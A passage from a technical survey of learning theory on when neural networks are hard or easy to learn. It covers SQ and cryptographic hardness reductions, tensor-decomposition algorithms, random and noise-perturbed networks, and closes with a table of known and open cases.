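This extends Theorem 7 to some other losses. The gradient of E[(f − y)⁴] has four terms, in which 1, y, y² and y³ are each multiplied by a function of x that does not depend on the target. The first term does not depend on w*, and Shamir's argument bounds how much each of the others varies with w*. The functions of x must have bounded mean squares, which here is a condition on f as well as ∇f. The same reasoning works for any loss that is a polynomial in the label.

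But it cannot work for every possible query. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) describes an obstacle found by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes. Suppose that any two targets in a finite list of real-valued targets give different labels to almost every input. Then almost every example (x, y) fits only one target on the list. If the targets are numbered in binary, the j-th query can return the j-th digit of the matching target's number. This digit is the same for almost every example, so it can be read even with a tolerance of 0.4. Shamir's proof uses 5·10²¹ directions at d = 1,000, so 73 such queries identify the target.

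These queries are useless in practice, since they require very precise labels and a search through the whole list. The SQ model allows them because it limits only the number of queries, not the time needed to compute them. The theorem of Song, Vempala and colleagues excludes them by limiting how sharply a query may change. The trick also fails when the labels are noisy. The lattice-based result of Song, Zadik and Bruna shows that periodic targets are then hard for every efficient algorithm, whatever loss it uses.

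### Two hidden layers and all SQ algorithms

Proving hardness for all SQ algorithms with exact labels requires targets that often agree with each other. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues found such a family among ReLU networks with two hidden layers. They start from parities on bit strings and transfer them to Gaussian inputs by refining a construction from Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021).

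We can turn a labelled bit string (b, y) into a Gaussian example by drawing the absolute values of d standard Gaussian variables and making the i-th one positive if bᵢ = 1 and negative if bᵢ = 0. This gives a standard Gaussian vector z whose signs encode b. The label y would be correct for a target that applies the parity to the signs of z. But the sign function jumps at zero, so a ReLU network, which is continuous, cannot compute it exactly.

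Daniely and Vardi replace the jump with a steep ramp between −δ and δ. They also subtract a penalty, which is zero if every coordinate is at least 2δ from zero and at least 1 if some coordinate is on the ramp. The new label is

[y − penalty(z)]₊.

The penalty pushes the output to zero wherever the ramp differs from the true sign. The label therefore depends only on y and z, and the learner can compute it without knowing the target. For d = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the penalty affects less than 2% of inputs, and the ramp has a slope of 5,000.

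The last ReLU in this formula adds a layer. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues remove it for functions that depend on the bits only through an integer with few possible values, such as the number of ones in S. They prove unconditionally that an SQ algorithm that learns these networks to a certain error of 1 over a polynomial in d needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The trick with binary digits fails because any two of the networks agree on a constant fraction of inputs. This was the first such bound for exact labels from ReLU networks of any depth, and they left open whether one hidden layer is enough.

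### Hardness for all efficient algorithms

Disguised parities are still easy to learn for an algorithm that looks at individual examples, since it can read off the signs and use Gaussian elimination. To cover all efficient algorithms, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues replace the parities with functions from a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding (LWR). Its inputs x and secret w are vectors of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. The label is the remainder of w·x after division by q, rounded to one of p < q levels. For example, if q = 16, p = 4 and w·x = 41, the remainder is 9, and the label is 2/4 because that is the level closest to 9/16.

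The labels contain no random noise, but the rounding discards information that would otherwise let the learner solve linear equations for w. If an efficient algorithm could learn ReLU networks with two hidden layers under Gaussian inputs, a quasipolynomial-time algorithm could distinguish LWR labels from random ones. The evidence that LWR is hard is somewhat weaker than for learning with errors. A known reduction connects the two problems only when the number of examples is limited relative to q, but a learner may use any polynomial number of examples. Cryptographers nevertheless conjecture that LWR is as hard as worst-case lattice problems, and have based several proposals for quantum-resistant encryption on it.

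Both constructions again use periodic functions. A parity is a periodic function of the number of ones in S, and an LWR label is a function of w·x with period q. Unlike Shamir's targets, these networks first convert their Gaussian inputs to discrete values. This requires an extra layer, but it removes the fine detail in the labels that the lattice algorithm for cosines relies on.

Daniely and Vardi's own hardness result uses local pseudorandom generators, which stretch n random seed bits into nˢ output bits for some s > 1. The generator computes each output bit by applying the same fixed rule to a constant number of randomly chosen seed bits. One candidate rule adds the parity of some of the chosen bits to the majority value of the others, modulo 2. If the parity bits are 1 and 1 and the majority bits are 0, 1 and 0, both the parity and the majority are 0, so the output is 0. Daniely and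 Vardi assume that for every s > 1, some rule produces outputs that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with an advantage of more than 1/3, even when the algorithm knows which seed bits each output uses.

To turn this into a learning problem, let the input encode a choice of seed positions and let the label be the resulting output bit. The target has the seed built into it. An algorithm that learned the target could predict new output bits, which is impossible for coin flips, so it would break the generator. Using the penalty construction, Daniely and Vardi conclude that no efficient algorithm learns ReLU networks with three hidden layers and d^ε neurons under Gaussian inputs, for any constant ε > 0. (They call this depth 3, since their output neuron is also a ReLU.)

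In 2021 the evidence for this assumption included proofs that suitable rules resist large classes of attacks, such as those based on semidefinite programming, linear algebra and statistical queries. Benny Applebaum had also derived it from the weaker-looking assumption that a similar generator is hard to invert. In 2026 Vardi still used the assumption as one of the standard starting points for proving that learning problems are hard.

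## What is known when both the target and the inputs are well-behaved?

When the inputs are Gaussian, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a target with one hidden layer and linearly independent weight vectors to any accuracy. If local pseudorandom generators exist, linear independence is not enough for polynomial-time learning when the target has a second hidden layer and a ReLU at the output. For fully random weights, whether polynomial-time learning is possible depends on the depth and on how small the error has to be.

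### One hidden layer and Gaussian inputs

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, study targets of the form

f(x) = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + aₘ[wₘ·x + bₘ]₊,

where the weight vectors have length 1 and the output weights aᵢ can have either sign. The inputs are standard Gaussian. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, their algorithm returns a ReLU network with at most m + 2 hidden neurons. Its running time is polynomial in d, m, the inverse of the error, the size of the parameters and 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix.

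The algorithm estimates the correlations of the labels with multivariate Hermite polynomials. For each degree k, these form a tensor, an array with k indices. For k ≥ 2 it equals

Σᵢ aᵢ·cₖ(bᵢ)·wᵢ^(⊗k),

where wᵢ^(⊗k) is the array of all products of k entries of wᵢ. With φ for the Gaussian density, the first coefficients are c₂(b) = φ(b), c₃(b) = −bφ(b) and c₄(b) = (b² − 1)φ(b).

The tensor for k = 2 is a matrix, and it doesn't determine the weight vectors. For example, any two perpendicular unit vectors u and v in the plane give the same matrix uuᵀ + vvᵀ, the identity. If the tensor has three or more indices and the vectors are linearly independent, there is only one way to write it as such a sum, and a classical method called Jennrich's algorithm finds that sum efficiently.

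Offsets complicate this, because a neuron with b = 0 contributes nothing to the third-order tensor and a neuron with b = ±1 contributes nothing to the fourth-order one. Every neuron contributes to at least one of them, so the algorithm decomposes both. The ratio of c₃ to c₂ then gives −b. The sign of each weight vector is still unknown, because [t]₊ and [−t]₊ differ only by the linear function t, which affects only degrees 0 and 1. The algorithm determines the sign from the first-order coefficients. Neurons with very large offsets are almost always linear or almost always zero on Gaussian inputs, so few samples give information about any one of them. The algorithm replaces all of these neurons with one linear function, which needs the two extra neurons.

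The method also works with more neurons than dimensions if the weight vectors' tensor powers of some fixed order are linearly independent. Awasthi and colleagues show that adding a little Gaussian noise to the weight vectors ensures this. In 100 dimensions, using second powers, the limit is 4,999 neurons, but the algorithm must then decompose a tensor with 10¹² entries.

Correlational queries are enough to estimate all these tensors. The CSQ lower bounds for one hidden layer don't contradict this, because they use targets with many weight vectors in a plane or another low-dimensional subspace. Perturbing those networks slightly at random would make them learnable.

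### What this says about gradient descent

Awasthi and colleagues show that the square loss is a weighted sum, over all k, of the squared distances between the predictor's k-th tensor and the target's. Gradient descent on the square loss is therefore an attempt to fit all the tensors at once, while their algorithm solves a few of them separately by linear algebra.

For networks without offsets, Awasthi and colleagues cite an analysis by Rong Ge, Jason Lee and Tengyu Ma, who used a formula of this kind to design a regularized objective and proved that gradient descent converges on it. The guarantee does not cover the loss people normally use. For networks with offsets, Awasthi and colleagues suggest their formula as a starting point for such an analysis but prove nothing about gradient descent. The other guarantees they mention are for very wide networks, and only for targets that a particular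 fixed kernel can approximate well.

So the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm does not explain why ordinary training works in this setting. It does show that, unlike with Shamir's periodic targets, the information available to gradient descent does not rule out success.

### Positive output weights

Two papers from October 2026 drop the condition on the weight vectors and require positive output weights instead. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns k ReLU neurons under Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. The earlier algorithms all took time superpolynomial in at least one of these.

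Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, obtains a similar result for neurons without offsets. The weight vectors may be arbitrarily close to each other. The returned network has at most k + min{k, d} neurons, so at most 100 for a target with 50 neurons. The labels may also be noisy, as long as their average at each x equals the target network's output, whereas the lattice algorithm for cosines fails with the slightest noise.

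### Shamir's own targets under Gaussian inputs

The targets in Shamir's Theorem 5 are sums of ReLU neurons with positive output weights, clipped at 1. Without the clipping, the 2026 algorithms would learn them under Gaussian inputs whatever the weights are.

When the output is clipped and the weights are random, a constant prediction already gives a rough fit. For example, with 48 neurons in 1,000 dimensions and random weight vectors of equal length, the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The neurons' outputs are therefore nearly independent, and the standard deviation of their sum is only about 21% of its mean. The sum is always small if the weight vectors are short, and if they are long it nearly always exceeds 1, so the clipped output is constant. Even at the worst length in between, the best constant prediction has a squared error of only about 0.02. By contrast, when an adversary picks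 the inputs after seeing the weights, the hardness result of Daniely and Vardi already applies at an error of 0.1.

High accuracy is another matter. Since the sum is never negative, the clipped target h satisfies

1 − h(x) = [1 − [w₁·x]₊ − … − [wₙ·x]₊]₊,

which is a network with one hidden layer and a ReLU at the output. Daniely and colleagues, in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, list exactly this architecture, with Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights, among the cases that were unsettled in 2023. The two 2026 algorithms don't cover it either, because of the output ReLU.

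### Adding noise to the weights of a deeper network

The main theorem of the same paper concerns networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output. The inputs are standard Gaussian. An adversary chooses all the weights and offsets, and then independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ perturbs each of them. If local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns these networks, even if its running time may be polynomial in 1/τ. Since the noise makes the weight matrices non-degenerate, learning is also hard when the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least 1 over some polynomial in d.

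As in Daniely and Vardi's earlier proof, the target has the generator's n-bit seed built in, and the input encodes which k seed positions to use. The encoding has k blocks of n coordinates. In each block, the coordinate for the chosen position counts as 0 and the others as 1. A Gaussian coordinate counts as 0 if it is below a threshold c, which happens with probability 1/n. Each block therefore contains exactly one 0 with probability about 1/e, and a random input is a valid encoding with probability about e^(−k). Because k is constant, this probability does not shrink as n grows, so valid inputs are common enough for the proof to use them.

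The target is

[1 − N₁(x) − N₂(x) − N₃(x)]₊,

where each N is a sum of ReLU neurons:

- N₁ is large if the generator's output bit for this encoding is 1;
- N₂ is large if the input is not a valid encoding;
- N₃ is large if some coordinate is too close to c to read reliably.

The target is thus 1 on most valid encodings whose output bit is 0, and 0 almost everywhere else.

The neurons have a safety margin against the noise. Except in a few borderline cases for N₃, either every neuron in a group receives an input of at most −1 and outputs zero, or at least one receives an input of 2 or more. The proof picks τ so small that the noise almost never changes a neuron's input by more than ½. Neurons with inputs of at most −1 then still output zero, and a neuron with an input of 2 or more still outputs at least 3/2, which is enough to make the final output zero.

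The proof also needs a way to label examples correctly for the noisy network without knowing the seed. The seed only affects the weights that feed the neurons of N₁. When the output bit is 0, these neurons are all off, so their weights are irrelevant. When the bit is 1, the network outputs zero whatever those weights are. An attacker can therefore draw the noise, compute every label from the generator's output bits, and run the learning algorithm. As in the earlier proof, the predictor's error on fresh examples then shows whether the bits came from the generator or from coin flips.

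### Noisy weights and noisy bits

Daniely and colleagues prove that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, learning is also hard for networks with only one hidden layer and a ReLU at the output, on inputs close to bit strings. Each input coordinate is a bit that equals 0 with probability 1/√d, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation ω. The weights are noisy too, and the learner may take time polynomial in both 1/τ and 1/ω. The argument is similar to the previous one, but the network doesn't need a layer that turns Gaussian coordinates into bits because the inputs are already nearly discrete.

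This input distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, one around each bit string, and the noise makes the weight vectors linearly independent. If Shamir's definitions are taken literally, both of his natural properties hold at once, and learning is still hard. But the definition seems too broad here, because the Gaussians can be so narrow that the distribution is smooth only on a tiny scale and otherwise looks like a set of bit strings.

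### Why small noise differs from random weights

In smoothed analysis, the learner must succeed whatever weights the adversary chooses before random noise is added. If the adversary sets them all to zero, the noise alone produces a random network. An algorithm that succeeds in the smoothed setting therefore also learns random networks.

The reverse does not follow, because the hardness proof uses noise too small to break the adversary's circuit. The weights can be as large as n³, while the noise is at most 1 over a polynomial in n. Noise as large as the weights would destroy the circuit, so Daniely and colleagues asked whether learning becomes easy with larger noise, particularly when all the network's weights are random.

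### Random networks of constant depth

Daniely and colleagues proved a positive result for constant accuracy in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*. The target network's weights are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1 over the number of inputs to its layer, as is common when initializing networks for training. The inputs lie on the sphere of radius √d, and their distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn.

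The proof replaces each activation function with a polynomial. For a fixed x on the sphere and a random first-layer weight vector w, w·x is a standard Gaussian, so the polynomial only has to approximate the activation function well on typical Gaussian values. If all the polynomials have degree n, a network of depth i becomes a polynomial of degree n^(i−1) in x. Most of the proof bounds how much the errors grow from layer to layer. A constant-degree polynomial has only polynomially many coefficients, so an efficient algorithm can learn it, and an earlier result shows that SGD on a ReLU network can too.

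To reach an expected absolute error ε on a network with N neurons and inputs in total, the algorithm takes time

N^O((14(L + 1)³/ε)^((i−1)·2^(i−1))),

where L is the largest slope of the activation function, scaled so that its output has a mean square of 1. For a ReLU network of depth 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 10²⁶, up to a constant factor. For certain smooth activations, the exponent grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

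The bound is very pessimistic for shallow networks. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic approximation to a ReLU has a mean squared error of only 2.3% of the ReLU's mean square, and the best polynomial of degree 4 reduces this to 0.9%. Replacing every ReLU in a random one-hidden-layer network with the quadratic gives an average squared error of 2.3% of the output's mean square. Such networks can be learned to moderate accuracy because they are nearly quadratic, and ordinary least squares can easily fit the 5,151 coefficients of a quadratic polynomial in 100 dimensions.

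Higher accuracy needs polynomials of higher degree, so the running time is not polynomial in 1/ε. Daniely and colleagues describe finding a fully polynomial algorithm as an open problem, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of two neurons. They add that such an algorithm could not rely on polynomial approximation or kernel methods, even for a single neuron. The tensor method of Awasthi and colleagues solves this problem for Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, since random weight vectors are linearly independent when there are at most d of them. Learning deeper random networks to high accuracy is an open problem even with Gaussian inputs.

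### Reconciling this with adversarial inputs

The required accuracy can't explain why random networks are hard in Daniely and Vardi's setting, because their result also concerns a constant error.

The order in which the inputs and weights are chosen matters most. The polynomial is accurate when x is fixed before the weights, because w·x is then typically around 1 in size. Someone who knows the weights can choose x to make w·x much larger. With 48 neurons in 1,000 dimensions, an input of length √d can make every w·x about 4.6 or −4.6, in any pattern of signs. At those values, the quadratic approximation to the scaled ReLU is off by 3.0, about twenty times its typical error.

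The scale of the inputs also matters. Daniely and Vardi allow inputs longer than √d by a factor of d^δ, for any small constant δ > 0, and clip the output at 1. Before clipping, the approximation error grows in proportion to the length of the inputs. To keep this error small compared with 1, the relative error would have to shrink as d grows, and the polynomial's degree would no longer be constant.

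### Random networks of growing depth

Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* that random networks become harder for SQ algorithms to learn when their depth grows faster than log d. Each input is a string of d signs, and every hidden layer has d neurons. The weights are Gaussian, and each neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum.

If two different inputs are not opposites and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the expected cosine after a random layer is (2/π)·arcsin(c). Applying this formula repeatedly to 0.9 gives 0.71, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22. Near zero, each layer multiplies the cosine by about 0.64. After many layers, nearly all pairs of inputs are almost perpendicular, so a random network's outputs on them are almost uncorrelated.

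For any fixed function g, the average squared correlation between g and a random network is an average of g(x)g(x′) times the correlation between the network's outputs at x and x′. The average squared correlation therefore falls exponentially with depth, and an SQ algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the depth to do noticeably better than chance. This bound is close to tight, since multiplying all the weight matrices together gives a linear function whose correlation with the network is about 0.8^h at depth h, or about 0.01 at depth 20.

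Das and colleagues conjectured the same for ReLU networks. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, proved it for a large class of activation functions, including the ReLU, normalized to have mean 0 and variance 1 on Gaussian inputs. Their networks also rescale the output of every layer to length 1. With inverse-polynomial tolerance, an SQ algorithm needs e^Ω(L) queries to predict the sign of a random L-layer network slightly better than chance. This holds with constant probability over the weights, whereas the earlier theorem only showed that some of the random networks are hard.

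The shift is essential for the ReLU. Without it, the outputs of a layer are never negative, and the cosine between two inputs approaches 1 instead of 0. A deep random ReLU network then gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length, which makes it easy to learn.

Experiments agree with the theory. Das and colleagues trained networks on 10 million examples labelled by random networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers. The trained networks had the same architecture as the target, except that they used ReLUs instead of the sign function. A standard score for ranking positive examples above negative ones fell from almost 1 for shallow targets to 0.5, or chance level, for deep ones. Making the trained networks up to twice as wide did not help. With sigmoid activations, the score was still 0.95 at depth 11 but then dropped suddenly, and they could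 not explain the drop.

An algorithm that looks at individual examples might still succeed, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. Das and colleagues give some evidence against this by showing that, on any small group of inputs, the outputs of a deep random network look almost like independent coin flips. They leave open whether these networks are hard to learn in the cryptographic sense.

### Steepness

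For Gaussian inputs, a short calculation shows what the hard targets have in common. Split a target h into parts of Hermite degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let pₖ be the mean square of the part of degree k. Then

E[‖∇h(x)‖²] = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

The parts above degree K therefore have a total mean square of at most E[‖∇h‖²]/(K + 1). If the average squared slope, E[‖∇h‖²], stays bounded as d grows, a polynomial of constant degree approximates the target to any constant accuracy, and least squares can find it in time polynomial in d. So under Gaussian inputs, a target can be hard to learn to constant accuracy only if it gets steeper as the dimension grows.

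The targets in the hardness results are steep. For a cosine with ‖w*‖ = 10, the average squared slope is about 2,000, while its average squared value is only ½. The network that reads pseudorandom bits from Gaussian inputs contains ramps of slope n². In random networks with shifted and scaled ReLUs, each layer multiplies the average squared slope by about 1.5, for a total factor of about 2,000 over 20 layers.

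Steepness alone does not make a target hard, since a single halfspace has a jump but is easy to learn. A bounded slope guarantees efficient learning only to constant accuracy, because the exponent in the running time grows as the error shrinks.

### A hard class with many easy members

Random networks of constant depth show that a class can be hard to learn even though most of its members are easy to learn, at least to constant accuracy. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* uses tree tensor networks as a simplified model to study what distinguishes easy targets from hard ones during training.

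These networks can compute any logical formula in which each variable appears only once. That includes all parities, so full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the whole class efficiently. Yet, as with the parity discussed earlier, the loss has no bad local minima for any target that the network can represent, provided the weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this condition. Bad local minima therefore cannot explain why some of these targets are harder to learn than others.

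The remaining obstacles are saddle points, which occur only where the network uses less than its full capacity. One is the half-learned state for the full parity, where every entry of every tensor equals ½. Moving a small distance r from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), which is 10⁻³³ times the constant for n = 64 and r = 0.1. The paper conjectures that hard targets in general create flat saddles like this one. It doesn't prove that typical targets avoid them or that gradient descent learns most targets efficiently, so its explanation is possible but not established.

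### Known and unknown cases

The table assumes exact labels. "Unknown" means that none of the results above settles the case, and "any" in the algorithm column means any polynomial-time algorithm.

| Hidden layers | ReLU at output | Weights | Inputs | Algorithm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | linearly independent | Gaussian | tensor decomposition | learnable |
| 1 | no | linearly independent | Gaussian | gradient descent on the square loss | unknown |
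| 1 | no | arbitrary, but positive output weights | Gaussian | the 2026 algorithms | learnable |
| 1 | no | arbitrary | Gaussian | CSQ | hard (no assumption) |
| 1 | no | arbitrary | Gaussian | any | unknown |
| 1 | yes | linearly independent | Gaussian | any | unknown |
| 1 | no | noisy | noisy bits | any | unknown |
| 1 | yes | noisy | noisy bits | any | hard (local pseudorandom generators) |
| 1 | yes | random | chosen after the weights | any | hard (random K-SAT) |
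| 2 | no | linearly independent | Gaussian | any | unknown |
| 2 | yes | linearly independent or noisy | Gaussian | any | hard (local pseudorandom generators) |
| constant number, wide enough | no | random | on a sphere, fixed before the weights | SGD | learnable to constant error |
| constant number, at least 2 | no | random | Gaussian | any, to high accuracy | unknown |
| more than order log d, sign neurons | no | random | random bits | SQ | hard (no assumption) |
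| more than order log d, sign neurons | no | random | random bits | any | unknown |
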